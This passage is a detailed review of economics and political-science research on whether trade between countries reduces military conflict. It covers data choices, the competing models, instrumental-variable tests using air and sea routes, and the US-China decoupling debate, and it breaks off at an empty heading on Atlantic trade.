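The difference in the periods studied cannot explain much of the disagreement. Barbieri first studied 1870 to 1938, when colonial empires might have changed the effects of trade, while Oneal and Russett first studied 1950 to 1985. But both sides later analysed much of the other's period, and each found what it had found before.

The choice of pairs matters more. Barbieri used every pair with trade data, while Oneal and Russett at first kept only politically relevant pairs, where the benefits of trade are clearer. Adding the other pairs could move a negative estimate close to zero, but Barbieri's estimate was positive. Russett and Oneal also found no evidence that unequal trade increased conflict, which contradicts Barbieri's results for extreme asymmetry.

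### What to do about missing trade figures

Governments at war seldom publish figures on trade with the enemy, and many poor countries have published few trade figures of any kind. When the figures for a pair of countries are missing, a researcher can drop the pair, count its trade as zero or estimate it. Barbieri dropped many of these pairs. Russett and Oneal counted most as zero after an official at the International Monetary Fund told them by telephone that members have to report all their trade, and that a blank therefore means there was none.

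How a study treats missing trade figures can reverse its result. Suppose 4 of 100 pairs of states that trade lightly have disputes, compared with 6 of 100 pairs that trade heavily. Heavy traders then have more disputes. If we add 20 pairs with no trade figures, 6 of which had disputes, and count their trade as zero, the light traders have disputes in 10 of 120 pairs, or 8.3 per cent, against 6 per cent for the heavy traders. Trade now appears to reduce conflict. This second result is right if the 20 pairs really did not trade, but the first is closer to the truth if they traded a lot without reporting it.

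In *Expanded Trade and GDP Data*, Gleditsch (2002) argued against dropping cases with missing data. A researcher who uses only the available figures leaves out the Berlin crisis, the Korean War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Gulf War. Gleditsch published a larger dataset that filled many of the gaps with estimates.

In *Trading Data*, Barbieri, Keshk and Pollins (2009) replied that the assumptions behind such estimates are often unwarranted, and introduced a new trade dataset for the Correlates of War Project. A missing trade figure may mean only that a country kept poor records. Fighting also does not necessarily bring trade to zero; Levy and Barbieri (1999) had already examined this question in *Sleeping with the Enemy*. In *On Ignoring Missing Data and the Robustness of Trade and Conflict Results*, Gleditsch (2010) answered that the critics offered few new empirical results and that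 the evidence still showed that trade between two countries reduces their risk of conflict.

Boehmer, Jungblut and Stoll (2011), in *Tradeoffs in Trade Data*, tested methods of handling missing trade figures on simulated data, where the researchers know the true effect. Replacing missing figures with estimates tended to exaggerate the effect of trade, by an amount that depended on the dataset. They also found that countries with missing figures differ systematically from countries with complete ones, so dropping them distorts the sample. The most careful approach is to try several methods and check whether the result holds.

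Data with better coverage has not always supported the commercial peace, however. Hauser used Gleditsch's expanded data for 1950 to 2000 and looked at which state started each conflict. States were more likely to start a conflict with a partner they traded with more, and they used more force when they did. This is a single dissertation, but it shows that Barbieri's result does not depend entirely on dropping the missing cases. But Peterson and Thies included Barbieri's salience measure in their own model of conflict, using data from 1962 to 2000, and found no significant effect.

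### Goenner: neither measure helps to predict disputes

Goenner's *Uncertainty of the Liberal Peace* merged the two sides' data for 1950 to 1992 and ran both models on the same 107,339 observations. In Barbieri's model, for a pair with average symmetry, raising salience by 0.1 roughly doubled the odds that a dispute would begin. The estimate was about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In Oneal and Russett's model, raising the less dependent state's trade by one percentage point of GDP cut the odds by about 19 per cent, but chance alone would produce an estimate this large about one time in eight.

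Goenner then checked whether each model's predictions improved when the other's were added. Both improved, so each contained information that the other lacked, and the test could not show which model was better.

The models also had different controls. Only Oneal and Russett's included the distance between the two countries and whether either was a major power, so the effect of salience estimated in Barbieri's model could include the effects of both.

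To avoid choosing between the models, Goenner used Bayesian model averaging. The method starts with a list of candidate variables, here all the trade measures and controls from both sides, which can be combined in tens of thousands of ways. It scores each combination by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for every extra variable:

BIC = −2 ln L + d ln N

L is the likelihood (a measure of fit), d is the number of estimated parameters, and N is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better, and each model gets a weight proportional to e^(−BIC/2). Goenner discarded every model with less than a twentieth of the best model's weight and averaged the rest.

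Eight models remained, and none included any trade measure. All eight included democracy, distance, shared borders and major-power status. Goenner got the same result using only politically relevant pairs, and again using Gleditsch's expanded data, which raised the sample to nearly 280,000.

Goenner reports a probability of zero that any of the trade measures has an effect, but this is partly because the method drops models whose weight falls below a cutoff. The penalty for adding a variable is strict in a sample this large. With 107,339 observations, a variable has to improve the fit by more than 11.6 (ln N) before the method prefers a model that includes it. A weaker variable can still survive the cutoff. Doubling the cutoff, to keep models with at least a fortieth of the best one's weight, did not change the results. With this wider cutoff, a trade measure added to the best model would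 have survived if it had been significant at about the 4 per cent level. None survived, including the salience measure that had looked strong in Barbieri's own model. Distance and major-power status therefore probably account for much of Barbieri's result after 1950.

Oneal and Russett's measure did no better. This matches what Russett and Oneal had found for all pairs of states when they used their critics' models on the same decades, but it contradicts what they had found for politically relevant pairs. However, Goenner's data start in 1950 and count all disputes, while some of the better evidence for the commercial peace comes from data going back to 1885 and from fatal disputes. Goenner also controlled for years of peace, which Oneal and Russett think hides part of trade's effect.

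## Martin, Mayer and Thoenig: trade with a rival against trade with everyone else

Barbieri, Gartzke and Li disagreed about the effect of trade between two countries, but they agreed that countries more open to trade in general have fewer conflicts. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig argue nearly the opposite. They argue that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while their trade with everyone else makes such a war more likely, because each can then buy elsewhere.

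Martin, Mayer and Thoenig started from the puzzle that world trade grew rapidly after 1950, yet disputes did not clearly become rarer. Disputes did become more local, with the average distance between the countries involved halving from 1950 to 2000.

### How a third country makes war cheaper

Suppose that in a war A and B would each lose 10 per cent of their consumption through destruction and another 4 per cent through lost trade with one another, or 14 per cent in total. Then a third country, C, starts to sell the goods that A has been buying from B, which halves A's trade loss to 2 per cent. A now has 12 per cent to lose and B still has 14. A has less reason to make concessions, and the two countries' combined loss from fighting, which sets the width of the bargaining range, has fallen from 28 to 26.

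Martin and colleagues build this into a bargaining model with private information. A dispute arises for reasons outside the model, and each government exaggerates how well it would fare in a war. If they exaggerate too much, the talks fail and the dispute escalates. The more the two countries would lose by fighting, the more exaggeration the talks can survive:

chance of escalation = 1 − (cost of war)² / V²

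cost of war = σλ/(σ − 1) + τ₁ × (imports from the rival) − (λ/(σ − 1) − τ₂) × (imports from other countries)

V measures how much private information the governments have, and λ is the share of productive capacity that a war destroys. War raises the cost of trading with the rival by τ₁ and with other countries by τ₂. The parameter σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's goods with another's. Imports are measured as shares of national income.

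The second term in the cost of war is Montesquieu's argument, and the third is new. A country that buys much of what it consumes from third countries depends less on what it and its enemy can still produce in wartime. Cheaper trade with third countries also draws purchases away from the rival, which shrinks the second term. A's new supplier can lower the cost of war in both ways.

The third term lowers the cost of war only if τ₂ is smaller than λ/(σ − 1), which means that fighting must leave trade with third countries mostly intact. Economists usually put σ at around 8. At that value, if a war destroyed 14 per cent of capacity, the prediction would reverse once the war raised the cost of trading with third countries by more than 2 per cent.

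Martin and colleagues checked this condition against trade records. In the year of a dispute, trade between the opponents fell by 22 to 38 per cent, depending on the method, and in their preferred model it took about 17 years to recover. The opponents' exports to third countries did not change significantly, and their imports from third countries fell by about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 8, a 5 per cent fall is equivalent to a rise in trade costs of less than 1 per cent. But most of these disputes were small, and a long war with a blockade would interrupt far more trade.

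The prediction can also reverse if goods complement each other. A factory that combines parts from B and C cannot use C's parts to make up for the loss of B's.

If trade becomes cheaper everywhere at once in a world of many countries, any two countries depend less on trade with each other, and the risk of war rises for every pair. If the world is divided into two blocs, each bloc's only outside trading partner is the other, so freer trade makes war between them less likely. Martin and colleagues therefore expect globalization to bring more local wars but fewer world wars, though they cannot test the prediction about world wars.

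### Estimates for 1950 to 2000

Bilateral openness is what two countries import from each other as a share of GDP, averaged over the two. Multilateral openness is the same measure for their imports from all other countries. If A and B each have a GDP of 1,000 and each import 20 from the other and 280 from elsewhere, their bilateral openness is 2 per cent and their multilateral openness is 28 per cent.

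Martin and colleagues count disputes that reached at least a display of force. They use trade figures from four years earlier to reduce the chance that the dispute had already cut trade. Their simplest relevant test covers only neighbours less than 1,000 km apart. In that group, doubling bilateral openness goes with 8 per cent lower odds of a dispute, and doubling multilateral openness with 21 per cent higher odds.

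Their preferred model covers all pairs with data, or 223,788 dyad-years, of which 1,223 had a dispute. It has many more controls, and it lets the effects of trade vary with distance, because distant countries seldom have much to quarrel about:

effect of bilateral openness = −0.236 + 0.038 × ln(distance)

effect of multilateral openness = 1.520 − 0.189 × ln(distance)

With distance in kilometres, these coefficients imply the following changes in the odds of a dispute:

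| Distance | Doubling bilateral openness | Doubling multilateral openness |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1% lower | 36% higher |
| 1,000 km | 2% higher | 16% higher |
| 8,000 km | 8% higher | 12% lower |

The evidence for the paper's thesis is therefore stronger for multilateral openness than for bilateral openness. Among nearby countries, multilateral openness is associated with many more disputes, while bilateral openness makes almost no difference, and its small benefit disappears at about 500 km. Beyond about 3,100 km, multilateral openness is associated with fewer disputes. Most pairs of countries are further apart than that, which may be why researchers who estimated a single effect of openness for all countries found that it was associated with peace.

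The results look different when only wars are counted. For two countries 300 km apart, doubling bilateral openness lowers the odds of war by about 21 per cent, and doubling multilateral openness raises them by about 16 per cent. These estimates are closer to what the theory predicts, but they are imprecise because the preferred sample has only 134 dyad-years of war.

When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the effect of trade between the two disappeared, but the effect of their trade with everyone else remained. They attribute the disappearance to poor trade records for countries in conflict, since errors of that kind push an estimate towards zero. That is plausible, but Green, Kim and Yoon's objection about old friends and enemies would also explain the disappearance.

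They also used the preferred model to estimate how the growth of trade had changed the risk of conflict. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, the average predicted risk in 2000 was 4.46 per cent. With bilateral and multilateral openness at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67 per cent. Thirty years of globalization had therefore raised the risk by about a fifth, roughly as much as erasing twenty years of peace between two neighbours would. Undoing only the growth in bilateral trade would have raised the risk to 4.81 per cent, while undoing only the growth in multilateral trade would have lowered it to 3.41 per cent. Bilateral trade reduced the risk by more than the coefficients imply for most pairs, perhaps because some pairs had traded almost nothing in 1970. For countries more than 2,000 km apart, the growth of trade hardly changed the risk.

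### Tariff preferences and remoteness

Using old trade figures does not rule out reverse causation, so Martin and colleagues also used two instrumental variables. The first is based on schemes under which rich countries charge lower tariffs on goods from poor ones, such as the one Europe began in 1971. These schemes give a poor country more trade with distant rich markets, and there is no obvious reason why they should affect a border quarrel with a neighbour. For each pair of countries, Martin and colleagues counted how many of the two received European preferences and multiplied the count by the pair's closeness to Brussels. They left out countries that had granted such preferences themselves.

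The second instrument is remoteness, which measures how far a pair of countries is from the world's large economies. When economies near the pair grow, the pair becomes less remote, and its members shift some of their trade from each other to outsiders. To keep past hostility from affecting the measure, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig excluded any third country that had ever been at war with either member.

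The bilateral effect disappeared when Martin, Mayer and Thoenig compared each pair of countries with itself over time, but it returned when they added the instruments. For countries 300 km apart, doubling bilateral openness lowers the yearly risk of a dispute by about half a percentage point, and doubling multilateral openness raises it by about one point. These changes are substantial because the average risk for countries this close is 4 or 5 per cent.

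A statistical test found no disagreement between the two instruments, but it would miss a flaw that affected both in the same way. Remoteness is the more doubtful instrument, because a growing economy next door may become a protector or a threat as well as a new market, and would then affect the risk of conflict in ways other than through trade.

### A replication on later data

Ito ran the same kind of model on data for 1976 to 2014, with fewer controls than in the preferred version. Neither bilateral nor multilateral openness had a statistically significant coefficient when trade was measured four years before the dispute. Both coefficients were significant and had the signs the theory predicts when trade was measured in the same year, but same-year figures are the most exposed to reverse causation.

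Ito's failure to find a significant effect of bilateral trade is less surprising given which disputes Ito counted. The count included only disputes in which a state used force. Ito describes this as the original definition, but the main results in the 2008 paper also include displays of force. When Martin and colleagues left those out, their own bilateral estimate was not significant either.

The result for multilateral openness is worse for the theory than Ito suggests. The model again lets the effect vary with distance, so the main coefficient applies only to two countries 1 km apart. For countries 300 km apart, the four-year-lag estimates imply that doubling multilateral openness is associated with about 13 per cent lower odds of a dispute. Even in the same-year version, multilateral openness is associated with more disputes only between countries less than about 170 km apart.

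Ito also reads the same-year results as showing that a 1 per cent rise in bilateral openness lowers the probability of a dispute by 61.5 per cent. The coefficient is −0.615, but because openness is in logarithms, a 1 per cent rise lowers the odds by about 0.6 per cent, and only for that imaginary pair 1 km apart. For a pair 300 km apart, a 1 per cent rise lowers the odds by 0.16 per cent, and a doubling lowers them by about 10 per cent.

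The instruments also failed when Ito rechecked them. Using the original computer code, Ito found values such as 5 and 8 in the tariff-preference variable, although at most two countries in a pair can receive preferences. Counting several donors' schemes might produce such numbers, but the 2008 paper describes only the European one. After Ito corrected the variable, tariff preferences no longer predicted trade in the expected way, and the estimated effects of trade on conflict were insignificant and sometimes had the wrong sign. The remoteness instrument failed too. Ito does not print these regressions or say which years they cover, so other researchers would have to repeat the work to see how much of the failure comes from the corrected error. Until someone does, the 2008 paper's instrumental-variable results deserve little weight.

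### Democracies and authoritarian states

Ito then built a different model that distinguishes the state that acts from its target, because Russia is more likely to use force against Ukraine than the reverse. It also controls for everything that affects one country in a given year, such as a recession or a change of government, and for everything about a pair that stays constant. This lets Ito test whether a pair has fewer disputes when its trade is unusually high for that pair and for those two countries in that year.

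Ito adds the type of government, sorting countries into democracies, authoritarian states and hybrids and estimating the effect of trade separately for each combination. Between two democracies, the coefficient on the logarithm of trade is −0.000493. Doubling trade adds 0.69 to its logarithm, so it lowers the probability of a dispute by 0.034 percentage points. Ito gives a figure of 0.05 points, but that is the effect of multiplying trade by 2.7. Between a democracy and an authoritarian state, doubling trade lowers the probability by only 0.008 points. Between two authoritarian states, the estimate is slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero.

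A fall of 0.034 points is about 8 per cent of the average risk in Ito's data, which is only 0.44 per cent. For disputes in which the acting state used force or went to war, the average risk is 0.23 per cent, and doubling trade between democracies lowers it by 0.030 points, or 13 per cent. If pairs of democracies have fewer disputes than the average pair, the relative effect is larger still.

Supply chains seem to matter more than trade in general. Ito measured how much each country's exports depend on parts and materials from the other, and found a coefficient of −0.00167 for pairs of democracies. This means that a 1 per cent increase in the linkage lowers the likelihood of a dispute by 0.0017 percentage points, not by 0.167 per cent as the paper states. Doubling the linkage lowers it by 0.12 percentage points, about a quarter of the average likelihood. This fits the argument about substitutes,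 since a manufacturer usually finds it harder to replace a specialised part than a shopper does to replace a shirt.

Another test comes closer to that argument. Following two other economists, Yakovlev and Spleen, Ito multiplied a country's trade with its partner by an index of how concentrated its trade is. The index is 0.1 for a country with ten equal partners and 1 for a country with only one, so the same trade counts for more when the country has few alternatives. Democracies that depended more on a partner by this measure started fewer disputes with it. Ito says that the effect is weaker for authoritarian states, but the coefficients imply that these states started more disputes with the partners they depended on more.

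Ito's explanation is that voters and firms can punish a democratic government that fights an important trading partner, while an authoritarian government has little to fear from them. The regressions do not test this directly. Trade between democracies may also rise when their governments are getting on unusually well, and the controls do not capture changes specific to one pair in one year. To address this, Ito added trade from the previous two years. Trade in the previous year still predicted fewer disputes between democracies. But for disputes involving force, that result was no longer statistically significant when Ito left out runs of three or more years of conflict.

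The classification matters too. Since about 2012 the index has counted Russia as a hybrid regime, a label that Ito admits is debatable.

### The United States and China

Mayer and Thoenig returned to the subject with Isabelle Méjean. In a working paper, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, ask what would happen to the risk of war if the United States reduced its trade with China. They define a country's opportunity cost of war as:

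ln(consumption in peace / consumption in war)

If a country would consume 100 in peace and 86.6 in war, the cost is ln(100/86.6) = 0.144, or 14.4 per cent.

In their model each leader has private information about how much a war would hurt, and states a figure. A negative figure amounts to a claim that the country would gain from war. If the two figures add up to more than zero, the countries stay at peace, and the one that stated the higher cost gives the other half the difference, for instance in territory or access to resources. Otherwise they fight. A leader who states a low cost gets better terms but is more likely to wreck the talks. When both leaders choose their statements as well as they can, the result is:

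chance of peace = (A's cost + B's cost)² / η²

The chance cannot exceed 1, and η measures how much private information the leaders have. In the earlier example, A and B each had 14 per cent to lose. If η is 30, a dispute between them ends peacefully with probability (28/30)², or 87 per cent. Once C's goods have cut A's potential loss to 12 per cent, the probability falls to (26/30)², or 75 per cent. The chance that a dispute leads to war therefore nearly doubles, from 13 to 25 per cent. When talks succeed, B now gives up something worth 1 per cent of consumption on average, whereas before neither side could expect a concession. The paradox in the title is that a country that depends less on its rival gains bargaining power but also makes war more likely.

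In an appendix on leaders who like war, Mayer and colleagues show that if B's leader would get a personal benefit from fighting equal to 2 per cent of consumption, the chance of peace falls just as it does when A finds a new supplier. Trade still restrains such a leader almost as much as any other, so this version does not explain why Ito finds that trade has so little effect under authoritarian governments. In slides from July 2025, Mayer and colleagues sketch an alternative in which an autocrat cares less about what ordinary people consume. Lost trade then matters less to the autocrat, which fits Ito's results better.

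For the United States and China, Mayer and colleagues combine trade data for 1995 to 2020 with an assumed conventional war that cuts each country's output by 13 per cent and raises the cost of trade between them by about half. The cost of such a war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 per cent of consumption. Lost trade accounted for about 1.3 percentage points of this, and destruction for nearly all the rest. The growth of trade raised the two countries' combined cost of war, which made peace more likely. But the United States came to depend more on China, which weakened its bargaining position. In the model, China made concessions in the mid-1990s worth 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace, but by 2015 it made none.

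They also assume that a war would raise each side's cost of trading with third countries by 2.6 per cent. Under the condition in the 2008 paper, with σ at 8, imports from third countries would then reduce the economic loss from a war only if it destroyed more than 18 per cent of productive capacity, which is more than they assume. The condition in Mayer and colleagues' new model is easier to meet. In the model's simplified form, the loss of productivity need only exceed the rise in those trade costs. So the claim that trade with third countries reduces the economic loss from war depends partly on which model of trade one accepts.

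Martin, Mayer and Thoenig simulate decoupling by raising the cost of importing Chinese goods into the United States by 25 per cent, starting from 2018. Imports from China fall to about a third of their previous level, and the chance that a dispute ends peacefully falls by about 3 percentage points. The cost of war falls for China as well as for the United States, because weaker demand for Chinese exports pushes down wages in China, and Chinese buyers then switch from American goods to cheaper domestic ones.

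Mayer and colleagues conclude that the best American tariff on Chinese goods is 8 per cent. A government that ignored the risk of war would set it at 13 per cent, because a large country can use a tariff to push down the price of its imports. If the chance of peace were below 60 per cent, the best tariff would again be 13 per cent or more, since limiting the damage from a likely war would then matter more than preventing it.

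The size of the decoupling effect depends heavily on η, which nobody can measure. Mayer and colleagues set it to the highest value at which the chance of peace in 2018 is still 1, so any fall in the combined cost of war creates some risk. Decoupling lowers that cost by only about 1.5 per cent, so if they had set η just 2 per cent lower, the same tariffs would have left the chance of peace at 1. They try higher values of η, which raise the risk of war even before decoupling, but not lower ones. They suggest that governments use diplomatic and intelligence assessments to choose the value.

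## Whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade

After Ito's recheck of the instruments in the 2008 study, it is still unclear how much of the link between trade and peace exists because peace encourages trade. Oneal and Russett's distributed-lag test does not settle this, because exporters can often anticipate better relations, so trade may rise before relations improve.

A third factor may also affect both trade and conflict. When two governments become friendlier, they tend to lower trade barriers and stop threatening each other, so trade and peace rise together even if neither affects the other. Other shared causes make trade look less peaceful than it is. Distance is one, since neighbours both trade more and quarrel more.

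| Influence | Trade | Conflict | If the researcher leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier governments | More | Less | Trade looks too peaceful |
| Firms expect a war that is really coming | Less | More | Trade looks too peaceful |
| Shorter distance | More | More | Trade looks too dangerous |
| Larger economies | More | More | Trade looks too dangerous |

### How much politics affects trade

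Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025) find in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* that political relations have a large effect on trade. They used a large language model to compile 833,485 political events between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2024. They scored each event from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative) and used the scores to measure each pair's relations year by year. Among 32 major economies, a lasting improvement in relations of one standard deviation raised trade between two countries by about 22 per cent in the long run. Relations between the United States and China worsened by about one standard deviation around the trade war of 2018.

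To check whether politics was driving trade, Fan and colleagues looked at 26 unexpected deaths in office and 56 close elections that changed the government, events that trade was unlikely to have caused. When relations improved or worsened around these events, trade responded in much the same way as in the full data. The test has a weakness, because a new leader who wants better relations with a country may also want more trade with it for economic reasons. Still, the result makes it unlikely that trade caused most of the changes in relations.

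Sanctions accounted for roughly 18 per cent of the response and tariffs for at most 2.7 per cent. Fan and colleagues could not separate the causes of the rest, though they found some signs that public attitudes towards the other country matter. The response was strongest between countries whose courts and legislatures do little to constrain the leader.

If relations between two countries improve, we should expect them to trade more, even if trade does nothing for peace. Researchers who want to measure the effect of trade on peace have to separate it from the effect of better relations on trade.

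### Estimating both effects at once

One approach is to write an equation for each direction:

conflict = a₁ + b₁ × trade + other causes of conflict

trade = a₂ + b₂ × conflict + other causes of trade

The commercial peace predicts that b₁ is negative. Researchers cannot estimate b₁ from the first equation alone, because an unexpected quarrel raises conflict and then, through the second equation, lowers trade. Low trade would therefore go with conflict even if b₁ were zero. To solve this, researchers usually predict each pair's trade from variables that affect trade but do not directly affect conflict, and use this prediction in the first equation in place of actual trade. The result therefore depends on which variables they leave out of the first equation.

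Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny did this in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Their estimate of b₁ was slightly positive, but chance alone would often produce one that large. In 2005 Hyung Min Kim and David Rousseau reported that trade significantly increased conflict. Goenner (2011), in *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict*, found that six of the variables in Kim and Rousseau's conflict equation did not match the original sources. One of these, the number of years two countries had been at peace, was recorded as zero for Canada and the United States in every year from 1920 to 1992. With the correct values, the effect of trade on conflict was no longer significant.

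In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) argued that both teams had left important causes out of the conflict equation. Economists usually explain trade with the gravity model, in which trade is proportional to the product of two countries' sizes (Hegre 2009, *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?*) and falls with the distance between them. Size and distance also affect conflict, so they belong in both the trade equation and the conflict equation. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny had left distance out of the conflict equation and used whether the two countries shared a border instead.

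Because of this choice, the conflict equation treats two pairs of countries with no common border as equally close, even if one pair is 500 km apart and the other 10,000 km. But the nearer pair trades more and has more disputes. With no distance term to account for them, the extra disputes show up in the regression as an effect of trade. When Hegre and colleagues added distance to the equation, trade significantly reduced conflict. Kim and Rousseau's equation had a different problem, inadequate control for size. Trade also reduced conflict in new estimates that allowed for the violence traders could have expected.

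Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins replied that distance is a poor measure of how easily two countries can fight. According to *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010), a press account of their work, researchers often measure distance between capitals, while wars generally happen around borders. They tried 36 versions of the analysis with different treatments of proximity, size and the definition of conflict. Goenner counts 8 in which trade significantly increased conflict and 8 in which it significantly reduced it, with no significant effect in most of the others. Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins concluded that the evidence for an effect of trade on conflict was "weak and inconsistent", while the evidence for an effect of conflict on trade was strong.

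Hegre and colleagues have the better argument about distance. A rough measure of proximity is better than none, especially when it also helps to predict trade. We also shouldn't decide the question by how many of the 36 versions support each side, since all those that leave out distance share the same fault.

They also argue that if violence harms commerce, trade must make conflict less likely unless leaders are irrational. This is less convincing, because a leader may not personally bear the cost of lost trade and, as Morrow argued, a country with more to lose may attract more threats. Even if the argument is right about the direction of the effect, it gives no reason to expect a large one.

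Goenner, whose earlier comparison of models had found no role for trade, tested whether the variables used to predict trade had no direct effect on conflict. The test requires at least two such variables. If they give very different estimates of b₁, at least one must affect conflict other than through trade. The 2004 and 2005 studies both failed the test badly. They had predicted trade using the sizes of the two countries' populations and economies, which can also affect the countries' power to fight.

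Goenner replaced these with trade in the previous year and the difference in land per person, since countries with plenty of land have reason to trade with crowded ones. Trade then significantly reduced conflict, and conflict reduced trade. But without distance in the conflict equation, the effect of trade was again not significant and the new variables failed the test.

Last year's trade is also a doubtful choice. If two governments have been on good terms for ten years, last year's trade reflects their friendship as much as this year's does. The test could miss this problem if the other variable is too weak to give a clearly different answer.

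### How an instrumental variable works

The variables researchers use to predict trade in these models are called instrumental variables. A more convincing instrumental variable would be a change in trade that had no political cause.

Suppose a new technology raises trade by 20 per cent for some pairs of countries and not at all for others. The annual risk of a dispute then falls from 0.40 to 0.36 per cent in the first group and stays the same in the second. If the technology affects conflict only through trade, the 20 per cent rise in trade must have lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points, or 0.02 points for every 10 per cent.

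The instrument must change trade noticeably, which researchers can check. It must also affect conflict only through trade, which they mostly have to argue for. Suppose the technology also lets people travel, and travel alone lowers the risk by 0.01 points. Trade then accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.04 points, so the estimate is a third too high.

### Cheaper air transport

The economist James Feyrer devised a promising instrument for a different question, the effect of trade on income. Feyrer (2009), in *Trade and Income*, used the fact that improvements in aircraft led countries to send more of their trade by air. This helped most where the sea route is much longer than the air route. Fan and colleagues write the idea as an equation:

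ln(trade) = β_sea × ln(sea distance) + β_air × ln(air distance) + fixed effects

As air transport improves, sea distance matters less and air distance matters more, so the two coefficients change over time even though the distances are fixed. Like Ito's model, this one includes fixed effects for each pair of countries and for each country in each year.

*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to military conflict from 1962 to 2014. Meissner, one of the paper's four authors, illustrates it in the CSIS analysis with two pairs of countries. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels 14,000 km, from the Baltic through the Suez Canal to the Persian Gulf, while the direct air route is under 3,000 km. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aviation did little for their trade.

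Suppose that over some period β_sea went from −0.8 to −0.5 and β_air from −0.1 to −0.4. The logarithm of predicted trade between Lithuania and Iraq would rise by 0.3 × ln(14,000/3,000) = 0.46, an increase in trade of about 59 per cent. Predicted trade would not change for a pair whose sea and air routes are equally long. The Lithuanian example is less apt historically than geographically, because Lithuania was part of the Soviet Union until the early 1990s.

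Luck and Meissner used this comparison of sea and air routes to estimate that doubling trade lowers the risk of conflict by roughly 30 per cent. The conflicts that did occur were also less intense. Trade made two governments less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals, so its effect may begin well before a crisis.

If the estimate holds in both directions, halving trade would raise the risk by about 43 per cent, because 1/0.7 is 1.43. Luck and Meissner similarly warn that broad attempts to reduce dependence on other countries will on average make conflict more likely. But the estimate comes from trade that grew because transport improved. A government that cuts trade with a rival also sends a political message and may be reacting to an existing threat, so the effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate implies.

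Luck and Meissner report the largest benefits in East and Southeast Asia, with China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines at the top. Trade grew very quickly there as the region became more peaceful, but the end of the wars in Indochina and China's change of course after Mao may also explain the peace. The regional ranking therefore adds little to the case for a causal effect, which depends on the comparison between sea and air routes.

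That comparison is less informative about countries that share a land border, because they can move goods by road and rail. Many of the most dangerous pairs of countries share a land border.

### The opening of Soviet airspace

For a second test, Feng and colleagues used a sudden change in flight routes. During most of the Cold War the Soviet Union let almost no foreign airlines cross its territory without stopping, so flights between Western Europe and East Asia usually went through Alaska or the Middle East. In 1985 the Soviet Union began to allow non-stop flights, and the trip from London to Tokyo fell from about 18 hours to less than 12 (Söderlund 2019, *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*). The change cut the shortest possible route between 126 pairs of countries by a median of 28 per cent. Trade between them jumped in 1986 and 1987, roughly in proportion to the distance saved.

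Luck and Meissner describe the two tests as independent, and it is encouraging that the results agree. The Soviet change was sudden, while aircraft improved gradually as many other things were changing. But both tests depend on aviation, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

### Planes also carry people

To check whether the growth in trade after 1985 came from cheaper air freight, Söderlund looked only at goods that seldom travel by air, which made up about 65 per cent of trade. The effect of shorter flights was slightly larger for these goods than for trade as a whole. It was also larger for specialised products, where buyers and sellers have more reason to meet, than for standard ones. Söderlund concluded that shorter flights raised trade mainly by making business travel easier, and in a 2020 draft attributed 85.3 per cent of the trade barriers associated with distance to the cost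 of such travel.

This is a problem for the instrument. If an engineer flies to Tokyo to sell machinery, the visit is part of trade, and any goodwill that results can be counted as an effect of trade. But flights also carry tourists, students and diplomats. If their contacts make governments less hostile, some of the 30 per cent reduction is due to travel rather than trade. It would help to know whether the reduction was larger where only passenger traffic grew or where only trade grew.

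Better aircraft may also have changed countries' military reach. Long-range transport planes can carry soldiers and weapons as well as goods, and they save the most time where the sea route is long. The true effect of trade would be larger than 30 per cent if this made distant countries more likely to clash, and smaller if it made them more careful. The Soviet test largely avoids this problem, because letting a Japanese airline fly over Siberia did little to strengthen any country's air force.

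But the Soviet decision was partly political. Söderlund attributes it to the Soviet Union's improving relations with the West and its need for the foreign currency that airlines paid for overflight. The improving relations are a possible shared cause of trade and peace, since the end of the Cold War could have made conflict less likely in Europe and Asia regardless of trade. This matters less than it may seem, because the affected pairs did not include the Soviet Union itself. The comparison is between pairs like France and Japan, whose routes changed, and pairs whose routes did not.

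The small number of disputes is a more serious limit. In Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's data, about 0.55 per cent of country pairs had a dispute in a given year. At that rate, 126 pairs would have about seven disputes in ten years, and countries as far apart as France and Japan would probably have fewer. A 30 per cent reduction would prevent about two of the seven. The Soviet test can therefore provide convincing evidence that shorter flights raised trade, but much weaker evidence about conflict.

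### Conflicting results from the same instrument

Fan and colleagues also used sea and air distances to test whether trade improves political relations. Their instrument strongly predicted trade among 32 major economies, but the estimated effect of trade on relations was indistinguishable from zero. This fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' finding that trade makes governments less likely to see each other as rivals.

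Wesseler (2024), in *The Ties that Bind*, used the same kind of instrument but got a different answer. Wesseler measured dependence by how far a country's real wages would fall if it stopped trading with a partner. This measure can differ greatly from the amount of trade. In 2007 China supplied about 8 per cent of Brazil's imports and about 10 per cent of Thailand's, but losing this trade would have cut real wages by about 1.2 per cent in Brazil and by more than 5 per cent in Thailand. A one-standard-deviation increase in dependence raised the similarity of two countries' votes at the United Nations by 0.76 standard deviations. More dependent pairs also had fewer disputes, but Wesseler presents this only as an association.

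The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because they measure different things. Two countries may vote alike on global issues and still quarrel over an island. Fan and colleagues used scores that are more relevant to conflict but tested only the largest economies, while Feng and colleagues used global data. Trade may also prevent fighting without improving relations, if governments that dislike each other hold back to avoid losing trade. This would explain a fall in disputes but not a fall in rivalries.

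Feng and colleagues still offer better evidence of a causal effect than the earlier regressions do, because political friendship cannot shorten the sea route from the Baltic to the Persian Gulf. The direction of their result is more certain than the 30 per cent figure, which could include some effects of travel.

### Atlantic trade and wars in Europe

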